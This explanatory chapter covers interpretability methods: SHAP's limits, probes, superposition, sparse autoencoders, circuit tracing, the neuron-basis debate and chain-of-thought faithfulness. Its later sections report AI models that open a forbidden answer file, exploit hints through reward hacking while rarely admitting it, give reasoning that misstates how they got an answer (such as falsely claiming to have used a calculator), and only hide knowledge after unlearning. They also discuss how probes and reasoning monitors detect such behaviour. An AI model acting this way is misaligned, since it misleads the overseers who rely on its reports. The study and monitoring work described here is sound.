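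Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, using such attributions to answer certain questions about a model's behaviour is not guaranteed to beat random guessing. One is whether raising an input variable would raise or lower the output, which a refused applicant needs to know. Another is whether the output responds at all to small changes in a variable, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

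Suppose a lender scores people by income alone, and someone who earns 3,000 euros a month scores 0.3 more than the baseline applicant, who earns 1,000. Because income is the only input, completeness requires its attribution to be 0.3. But the score may still be rising at 3,000 euros, or it may have peaked at 2,900 and be falling. A flexible model can do either, and the attribution is 0.3 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether earning slightly more would raise or lower the score.

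An attribution of zero also doesn't show that an input has no effect. In the staircase light example from the section on neural networks, the light is off when both switches are up. Compared with both switches down, each switch gets an attribution of zero, because its effect is +1 if it is raised first and −1 if it is raised second. Yet flipping either switch would turn the light on. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

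The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show how often SHAP misleads people in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues add experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images, in which these methods also failed to reveal how the models behaved. Linear models are an exception, because they are simple enough for most attribution methods to identify correctly. For tiny changes to the input, the plain gradient is reliable, but SHAP and integrated gradients are not, because they also depend on how the model behaves near a distant baseline.

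They propose deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times to find out. For the refused applicant, the bank could try every combination of zero to two missed payments and zero to two loans. That takes nine runs, five of which end in approval. With thirty input variables, nobody can try every combination, but the applicant is unlikely to ask about all of them.

Defenders of SHAP can reply that it correctly answers a different question, which is how to divide the output's difference from the baseline among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee list three properties one might want from an attribution: the scores should add up to the output, a missing variable should get nothing, and a variable's score should not fall if the model changes so that the variable contributes at least as much in every combination. They show that only Shapley values have all three. For that question,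 0.5 for each switch is the right answer for both alarms, and the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not contradict it.

The reply is sound, but few people outside game theory want to know how to divide a difference fairly. They want to know what would happen if something changed, or whether the model uses a variable that it should ignore. Attributions can help with the second question by suggesting where to look. A high score for a patient's ID number would be a good reason to remove it and retrain, but a low score for race wouldn't be enough to stop checking whether the model uses it.

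### Robust explanations and faithful ones

Paterakis and colleagues observe that there is still no standard way to evaluate explanations, and for most large models nobody knows the correct explanation to compare them with. Schuster and Boge propose checking for consistency instead. They first ask that each method give similar explanations for similar cases and different ones for different cases. They then ask that methods with the same goal agree about the same output, but still differ where they should.

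Guided backpropagation fails the requirement that different cases get different explanations, since it gave the same maps for trained and scrambled networks. SHAP and integrated gradients also fail it for the two alarms when the baseline is both switches off. Checking only whether the methods agreed would have missed this. Schuster and Boge allow that different cases sometimes deserve the same explanation, and they say that how similar is similar enough depends on context. They treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for trust. Their proposal is conceptual, and nobody has yet measured how often explanations that meet the criteria are correct.

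Scientists commonly train an accurate model, explain it with a method such as SHAP and present the result as a discovery about nature. Accuracy shows that the model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness shows that the explanation matches the model. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even perfect accuracy and faithfulness would not show that the model reaches its predictions in the way that nature produces the outcomes.

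In the pneumonia models, a faithful attribution for an asthmatic patient would correctly show that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, but it would be wrong to conclude that asthma protects people with pneumonia. Oh and Jin accept that such a finding can suggest a hypothesis, if independent theory or experiments back it up.

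## Explaining behaviour by what happens inside the network

An attribution relates a model's inputs to its output without describing the computation in between. SHAP gives the two staircase networks the same scores because it runs them only with each switch fully up or fully down, and their outputs always match at those settings. Finding out that one network counts the switches while the other compares them requires looking at the neurons.

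*Mechanistic interpretability* tries to explain the behaviour of large networks by what happens inside them. Researchers first find a pattern of activity that may represent something a person can name, called a candidate *internal feature*, and work out what it represents. They then change the feature and check whether the model's behaviour changes as they predicted. If it does, they trace how the feature combines with others to form a *circuit* that produces the output.

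### What a probe shows

A *probe* is a small model that predicts something about the input from a network's internal activity. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the crudest version using an imaginary network with three neurons. Researchers average each neuron's activity over many texts about cats and get 0.8, 0 and 0.35. To score a new text, they can multiply each neuron's activity by its average and add the results. A text with activity 1, 0.2 and 0.4 scores 0.94, and one with 0.1, 0.9 and 0 scores 0.08. More often, researchers fit a logistic regression to labelled examples, with the neurons' activity as the inputs.

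A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. For example, the third neuron of the comparing network computes relu(x₁ + x₂). Its activity is 2 if both switches are up and at most 1 otherwise, so a probe with a cut-off of 1.5 detects "both up" without error. But the neuron's output weight is zero, so deleting it does not change how the light behaves.

A large probe may also compute the answer itself from raw information that the original network never processed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, suggest testing for this by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those almost as well, its accuracy on the real task is little evidence about the network.

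A probe used as an alarm may only need to detect that a signal is present. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic uses probes to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user. Goodfire, an interpretability company, goes further and uses signals from inside the model as part of the reward. In one experiment, models solved maths puzzles with a file of answers at hand and an instruction not to open it. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time, and Goodfire's method used a probe to penalise this. But once the probe is part of the objective, training may favour any activity that the probe misses, including activity that accompanies cheating. Goodfire has so far tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest systems.

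### Five concepts in two neurons

A probe needs labels, so it can detect only what someone thought to label. An alternative is to see which inputs activate each neuron. This was difficult in early attempts because some neurons were *polysemantic*, meaning they responded to seemingly unrelated things. A well-known example, in an image network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

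The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more internal features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the neurons' joint activity. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with five concepts in two neurons. If the neurons can be positive or negative, the five directions can be spread evenly around a circle:

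| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 1 | 0 |
| River | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Court | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Piano | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Snow | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Later layers check for a concept by multiplying each neuron's activity by the matching number in that concept's row and adding the results. A text about pizza gives 1 for pizza, 0.31 each for river and snow, and −0.81 for each of the other two, so a cut-off of 0.5 finds the right concept. Neither neuron means anything on its own, since neuron 1, for example, contributes to all five concepts.

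The network can make mistakes when two concepts occur together. Pizza and court together produce activities of 0.19 and 0.59, which give scores of 0.19 for pizza, 0.19 for court and 0.62 for river. The network would therefore misclassify a text about a lawsuit over a pizza as being about a river. If each concept occurs in one text in a thousand, independently of the others, a given pair occurs together in one text in a million, so representing the extra concepts may improve the network's performance more than such mistakes reduce it.

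*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons, from polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several features. With more features than neurons, some neurons have to respond to several features, but a neuron can also do so when there are enough neurons for every feature. Suppose a network with two neurons stores only pizza and river, in the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Neuron 1 responds to both concepts, although each could have had its own neuron.

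### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, researchers have to recover the directions without knowing them in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a sum of a few active features and then rebuilds the activity from them. Its loss has two parts:

loss = squared error of the rebuilt activity + λ × sum of the features' activities

The second part penalises the autoencoder for high total activation. Pizza at 1 rebuilds the activity (1, 0) exactly, and so do river and snow at 1.62 each, because their values for the second neuron cancel. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for pizza alone and 0.32 for the pair, so training moves the autoencoder towards the pizza explanation.

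The autoencoder's preference for low total activity can also produce a wrong description. When pizza and court are both present, activating both features gives a total activity of 2, but activating river at 0.62 reproduces the same two numbers. The autoencoder therefore represents the text with river, a concept that is not in it.

Real autoencoders must also learn the directions. Developers run a large amount of text through the language model, record the activity at one layer and train the autoencoder on the recordings. A person or another language model then reviews the texts associated with each feature and labels the feature, as Goedecke explains in a blog post.

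In 2024, Anthropic used the method on Claude Sonnet, one of its commercial models. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reports that the researchers identified millions of features, for cities, people, chemical elements and pieces of program code. They found features for Alcatraz and the Hitchcock film *Vertigo*, which is set in San Francisco, near one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They wrote that they had found only a fraction of the features, had no estimate of the total, and might need more computation to find them all than was used to train the model.

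Labels can look more precise than the features are. Astral Codex Ten reports that a feature labelled "God" might also respond to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Different teams working on the same model also got different features. This is not very surprising, because researchers have to choose λ and the number of features, and different choices produce different dictionaries.

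The autoencoder also leaves out some of the network's activity. In a LessWrong comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated how much worse a language model's predictions become when the rebuilt activity replaces the original. They usually became about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. This estimate was for one autoencoder at one layer, and tracing a circuit requires several. He also warned that an ordinary loss figure obscures the damage, since a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

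### Changing a feature

To test a feature's label, researchers set the feature to a chosen value and run the rest of the network. When Anthropic's researchers fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.

That result supports the label, but ten times a feature's maximum is far outside the range that occurs in normal use. Turning a feature up shows that it can influence the output. To find out whether the network was relying on it, researchers can turn it off on ordinary inputs. The best test is to predict a particular change, such as a different answer to a question, before intervening, and then to repeat the intervention with a random direction of the same size. If the random direction disturbs the answer just as much, the label doesn't explain the change.

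Turning a feature off can also fail to show that the network uses it. Suppose a network contains two copies of the same neuron and needs only one. Deleting just one has no effect, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces several circuits in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the connection between the two cities, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then identify the capital of Texas.

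The researchers drew an *attribution graph*, which shows how much each internal feature contributed to the others on one prompt. To do this, they trained a *transcoder*, a model similar to a sparse autoencoder, to predict the output of a layer of neurons using a few active features. They then replaced the neurons with these features. They also held the attention fixed, so that each piece of text drew on the others exactly as it had in the original run. With these changes, the calculation linking two features involves only multiplication and addition, so one feature's contribution to another is its activity times the weight of the connection.

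The graph for this prompt has two main paths. On one, the word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas. On the other, the word "capital" activates features that push the model to name a capital. The two paths meet in a feature for saying "Austin". Suppose that the Texas feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of weight 1.5, that the "name a capital" feature has an activity of 1 and a weight of 2, and that a direct connection from Dallas adds 0.5. The Austin feature then receives 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5. (These numbers are invented, but the graph does contain a weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model partly takes the shortcut too.)

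The graph is still a hypothesis about the original model, because the transcoder only imitates that model. So Lindsey and colleagues intervened in the original, suppressing the Texas features and putting in features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". With features for China, it answered "Beijing". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced either answer, so the intervention is stronger evidence than the graph alone.

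The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even for those prompts, the graph contains uninterpretable error terms for whatever the transcoder got wrong. Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph also cannot explain why the model drew on the word "Dallas". In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) tries to fill that gap in GPT-2, a much smaller model, with separate transcoders for the queries and keys that direct attention. About 10 to 20 features are active for each token.

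Intervening on a larger part of the network can show that the part matters without showing the steps of the computation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Anima, Bicameral*, Claude loses its ability to reason across several steps without its "J-space", a structure that Anthropic has compared to the global workspace in theories of the human mind. Nobody could have worked out the route through Texas from this loss of ability alone.

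### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The same procedure works for agents. As discussed in the section on reinforcement learning, observers explained the Atari agents' behaviour by attributing intentions to them, but these explanations failed when someone moved the bricks. Bush and colleagues (2025) tested a similar explanation properly in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

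In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The agent that plays it learned from rewards alone. Its designers gave it no rules for looking ahead, but its network has a memory and runs several rounds of computation before each move.

Bush and colleagues first decided what a plan would have to contain. For every square of the board, they trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes predicted far more accurately from the agent's internal activity than similar probes did from the picture of the board, so they were not simply solving the level themselves.

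The probes show the plan forming during a game. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet, and the agent drops a route that turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first few moves, its plans became more accurate.

In levels with a short route and a long one, the researchers then intervened by adding the probe's direction for the long route to the activity at the relevant squares. The agent generally took the long route, as they had predicted. The saliency stories lacked this kind of evidence. The result covers only one kind of network in one small game, and the researchers chose the two concepts themselves, so the agent may also use others that nobody has probed for.

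In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero had learned and people had not. They searched for directions in the network's activity that separate the lines of play it preferred from inferior ones. They kept a concept only if it was largely absent from human games and a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples. Four grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the concepts, and all of them got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, and had to put the concepts into words themselves.

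### The argument over single neurons

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders and transcoders because they thought single neurons were hopeless to interpret. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that the field, including himself, had misread the evidence for superposition. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous.

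He now interprets the neuron as detecting a V shape, found in both the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. It also responds to the corner of a pool table, and round shapes suppress it. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as the common factor.

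Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity, in which a neuron seems to respond to unrelated things, arises because neurons extend from one pattern to related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The newsletter thezvi quotes another example, in which a neuron responded to "pr", to seemingly random strings in web addresses, and to some Bengali. The addresses contained "pr" words when decoded.

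Researchers can study a network's neurons directly if the network groups related concepts in the same neurons. If it instead puts unrelated concepts together where there is room, researchers first have to separate them with a second network.

Explaining a network in terms of its neurons has a mathematical justification. Apart from special cases, the neurons of a relu layer, unlike the queries and keys of a transformer, can only be reordered and rescaled without changing what the network computes, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. The neuron, unlike the single weight, is therefore a unit of the network's computation rather than one the researcher chose, though people may not be able to name what it computes.

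A neuron in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, multiplies two weighted sums, one of which acts as a gate. Its activity can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each direction is called a *pole*. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary. The numbers depend on how weak a response is counted and what is regarded as a single job. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats.

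As thezvi points out, newspapers unfairly compared the 90% with the roughly 2% of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI could explain in 2023. The older result is for GPT-2 XL, an earlier and smaller model, and it used a harder test, in which a short written explanation had to account for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. Only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons (1.7%) passed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern tools and found one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. Sampling error could shift that figure by about four percentage points either way, and the change in what counts as success could shift it far more.

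### What the companion paper tested

Goodfire published the technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which runs only some groups of its neurons for each token. The essay studies a different model.

To test how much of the activity matters, they first switched off the weakest 92.2% of activities in these groups in every run. The model's loss rose by 2.9%, which they call modest. Bushnaq's warning about losses applies here too. Under the invented scaling law from the section on training, each hundredfold increase in computation halves the gap between the loss and 2. A 2.9% rise would take a model from 2.25 to about 2.32, the loss expected with about a fifth of the training computation. The rise may therefore matter more than it seems, though the fifth is not a measurement of Qwen.

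Next, the researchers traced what drives each neuron and what later neurons do with its output, and sorted the cases into *modes*, or distinct functions. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but the researchers accept that some are truly polysemantic.

AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them for other models to use. From a description alone, a model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire. When the neuron was deleted, the model could imitate its strong activity well enough to repair 73% of the damage that any such imitation could repair. It could also write text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

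The last test is the most impressive, since a vague description would be unlikely to beat 10 billion tokens. The 95% is weaker evidence, because the comparison was with random text. To show that a description is exact, the model would have to distinguish a passage about Colorado from one about Utah, not just from a random one, which is easy. The 95% is weaker still for neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, and the model is right 95% of the time whether or not it fires, then among a million passages the model correctly finds 950 and wrongly flags about 50,000.

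Goodfire sells interpretability, and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. The company gains if people believe networks are readable. But it built earlier products on sparse autoencoders, which its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* calls the most successful class of interpreter models so far, so the essay also counts against the company's own past work.

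In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written during a fellowship at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model makes the model more likely to output "John", whether the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs mix hacking with the Bible, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

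Researchers have found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent related concepts, so a fact can be spread across them and still be readable. But a reader would have to combine information from all of them, because the short description of any one neuron would not show the fact.

Older networks fit the claim less well. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* examined AlexNet, an early image network, and found that neurons explained it worse than principal components, the directions along which its activity varies most. Cammarata could accept this, because he blames the architecture of old networks for their neurons being hard to interpret. When he retrained InceptionV1 with modern improvements, at the same size and on the same data, he judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in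 its last layer easy to interpret, where he had previously found almost none.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told the press that the work is interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he also thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The V-shape neuron may illustrate his concern. If the label has to cover cats, cars and pool tables, a patient observer may always find some property they share, and then no neuron could ever count as polysemantic. Using the label to predict new cases, as the companion paper does, guards against this.

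His other objection concerns completeness, and better labels would not resolve it. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that takes part in a plan to seize power whenever a neuron for socks is also active. Both labels would be correct, but the danger would come from the combination. Also, in a network with a million neurons, and so two million poles, leaving 3% unexplained means leaving out 60,000 poles. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* discusses a similar, older worry. Its architecture made neurons easier to read, but the developers suspected that many other features were still present and were no longer visible in the neurons.

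The new results make it easier to explain a single surprising output, since a few strongly active neurons with tested descriptions may be enough. They help much less in showing that a model contains nothing harmful.

### Two circuits for one light

Even with perfect labels, more than one circuit may fit. Suppose a staircase network contains both the counting pair of neurons and the comparing pair, adds their outputs, and turns on the light if the total is above 0.5. The total is 2 when exactly one switch is up and 0 otherwise.

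The usual procedure is to look for a small part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own. Following it, one researcher deletes the comparing pair, finds that the light still works in all four cases, and reports that the network counts. A colleague gets the same result after deleting the counting pair instead, and reports that the network compares.

In the dimmer example, when one dimmer is at 0.4 and the other is fully down, each pair outputs 0.4, which is too little to turn on the light. The whole network outputs 0.8 and turns it on, so neither report describes the network correctly.

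In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) asked how common this is. They trained networks on logical rules like the one for the staircase light, and kept the networks small enough to check every possible circuit and interpretation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and different algorithms could match the same network's activity equally well. The explanations were therefore not what statisticians call *identifiable*, because the evidence did not single one out.

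Such toy networks may exaggerate the problem, because four input cases rule out few explanations. An explanation of a circuit in a language model has to hold for far more varied inputs. But researchers usually test it on a few dozen similar prompts, and nobody can search a large network exhaustively for alternative explanations. Researchers who report a circuit should therefore say on which inputs it holds and which alternatives they tried to rule out.

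### Networks built to be read

*A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes two responses to superposition: extracting features from an ordinary network, and designing an architecture that discourages superposition. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took the second approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small language models on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections.

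One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it. An early neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end. The researchers could draw this whole circuit, and the model still did the task when they disabled everything else. Across their tasks, circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss.

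Such models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of equal ability, so nobody will build a leading chatbot this way soon. Researchers may still use them to learn what circuits look like before searching for circuits in ordinary networks.

### Starting from a practical problem

DeepMind's interpretability team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority for a more practical reason. The team's *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (Smith et al., 2025) reported that a plain linear probe detected users with harmful intentions almost perfectly, including in kinds of request that had not appeared in training. Probes built on the autoencoder's features did worse, particularly on the unfamiliar requests. Later that year, Nanda and colleagues proposed in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers start from a concrete problem, try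 the simplest method first and measure whether it helped.

Researchers disagree about whether autoencoders are also worse at steering a model. *AxBench* claims in its subtitle that even simple baselines outperform them, while a reply to the paper claims that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. A Stanford page, *Methodological disaster zone*, mentions both.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a similar test of single neurons, picked out by an AI agent or a simple search. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also need no labels, which is an advantage when nobody yet knows what to look for.

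The two researchers used this to examine models that had undergone "unlearning", extra training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Such models score worse on questions about the subject, so a tester who only asked questions would conclude that the training had worked. Evidence from the neurons suggested that most of the methods had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

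## Using the system's own stated reasoning

Anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer and get a reply in plain English. Many models also write out a series of steps, known as *stated reasoning* or a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers often treat this text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also regarded them as a way to make a model interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

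A model's stated reasoning looks like an explanation because the training data contain many explanations by people, such as worked solutions in textbooks. But the model produces it with the same parameters as its other output. Training favours text that a person might have written or that leads to a high reward, and does not normally check whether the text matches the computation inside the network.

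### Before the answer and after it

Suppose the manager of the pizza shop asks a language model which of two orders the courier should take first. If the model writes "the station is closer" before picking the station, that sentence is part of the input when it makes the choice. If it writes the sentence only afterwards, when the manager asks why, the sentence cannot have affected the choice.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can therefore be part of the computation that produces the answer, though it doesn't have to be. A justification written afterwards is a separate output, which may or may not describe how the model produced the answer.

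### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues compared a model's explanation of its answer with the computation that produced it. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59 and drew an attribution graph of how it arrived at 95. The graph contains two parallel paths.

One path works with approximate sizes. A feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to one for a sum near 92. The other path works with last digits. Features for the 6 and the 9 lead to a feature for adding numbers that end in those digits, which leads to one for sums ending in 5. Neither path is enough by itself, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

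The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). This is the method taught in school, and it gives the right result, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal a problem. The reply is partly correct, since the network does combine the 6 with the 9. But the graph shows no carrying. The researchers also drew the graph for the conversation in which they asked for the explanation, and it showed the same two paths.

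Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and it learned to add because gradient descent found parameters that produced correct sums.

The graph relies on an imitation of the network, but an experiment on the model itself supports part of the graph. The feature for 6 and 9 is also active when the model adds 36 to 1959 to work out when volume 36 of a journal was published. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for 9 and 9, the answer changed from 1995 to 1998. Other models besides Claude also use unusual methods. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add by manipulating it.

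Reasoning written before the answer can also misrepresent the computation. In another example, a user asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude cannot compute this cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 times 0.8 is 4, but the graph shows that it got the 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the user suggested no answer, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and apparently guessed.

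For the square root of 0.64, by contrast, the graph shows that the model actually computed the square root of 64. The researchers confirmed the difference by changing the user's suggestion. The cosine reasoning always ended at the new suggestion, while the square-root reasoning always ended at the right answer.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Changing a suggestion requires no access to the network's internals, so researchers can do it thousands of times. In a *hint experiment*, a model first answers a multiple-choice question, say with B. It then gets the same question with a hint that points to C, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the answer changes to C, the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. The model's faithfulness rate is the share of these changed answers for which the reasoning mentions the hint.

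Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two models six kinds of hint and checked how often their reasoning mentioned the hints they used. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly before the improvement levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, a form of reward hacking, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

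Young ran similar tests on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and classified the reasoning in two ways. In one, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. In the other, a keyword search classified the clear cases, and a panel of language models classified the rest.

| Model | Chen and colleagues | Young, Claude as judge | Young, keywords first |
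|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | – | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | – | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | – | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | – | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | – | 39.7% | 37.1% |

The three figures for DeepSeek-R1 show how much the rate depends on the test. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen and colleagues', his judge applied a broader definition, and the model itself may have changed in the meantime. For hints about a professor, the keyword procedure gave an average of 97.3% and Claude gave 53.9%, because reasoning can mention a professor without giving the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer.

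The kind of hint mattered more than the size of the model. According to Claude, the reasoning acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those that claimed the model had given the same answer before. Chance may explain part of this gap. The hints about an earlier answer changed only 650 of 5,976 answers, and some answers change whenever the wording of a prompt does. If 3% of the answers had moved to the hinted option by chance, about 180 of the 650 would be wrongly counted as unfaithful. The reasoning would then have acknowledged the hint in 49% of the other 470.

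People who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the information. They may instead leave it out because final answers are usually short.

### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

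In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint experiments confuse an incomplete explanation with a false one. A network performs many computations in parallel, so no short text could list everything that influenced an answer. A hint can also influence the answer by shaping the reasoning without being mentioned in it, for instance by leading the model to write down arguments for the hinted answer.

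They tested three small models and found that at least 80% of the reasoning texts failed the hint test. They then replaced each failed text with three dots. For one model given the professor hint, the answer changed in about 20 to 40% of cases, so in those cases the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it left out the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question repeatedly. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one reasoning text mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. They take the increase as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But if each attempt independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 attempts would also give 89%. At that rate, someone who read a single explanation would find no mention of the professor about seven times out of eight.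 For hints hidden in the question's metadata, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

Incompleteness may be excusable, but it does not help a refused loan applicant if the missing factor is the one that decided her case.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

The hints in these experiments were easy to use. A model that reads "the answer is C" can pick C without writing anything down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why harder tasks are different. In a transformer, each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and the results of later layers can return to earlier ones only through the text. Suppose a network has enough layers for two steps of arithmetic per token. If a problem takes ten steps in sequence, the network has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

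METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested whether such reasoning is more informative. METR gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. In one clue, a donkey bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta, leaving 8 inches, and the answer to the problem is the original length plus 4, which is 15. A model that gives this answer has almost certainly used the clue, because the answers were whole numbers that it could not easily guess.

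METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, and found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for working it out. This standard is more lenient than that of Chen and colleagues, because reasoning that computes 8 + 3 + 4 passes even if it claims that the numbers came from a dream. The reasoning often failed the stricter standard of mentioning the clue, even when the clue was difficult.

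The lenient standard may be enough for detecting cheating. A second language model, which saw the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that did not. However, METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and a model that cheats unprompted might write its reasoning differently.

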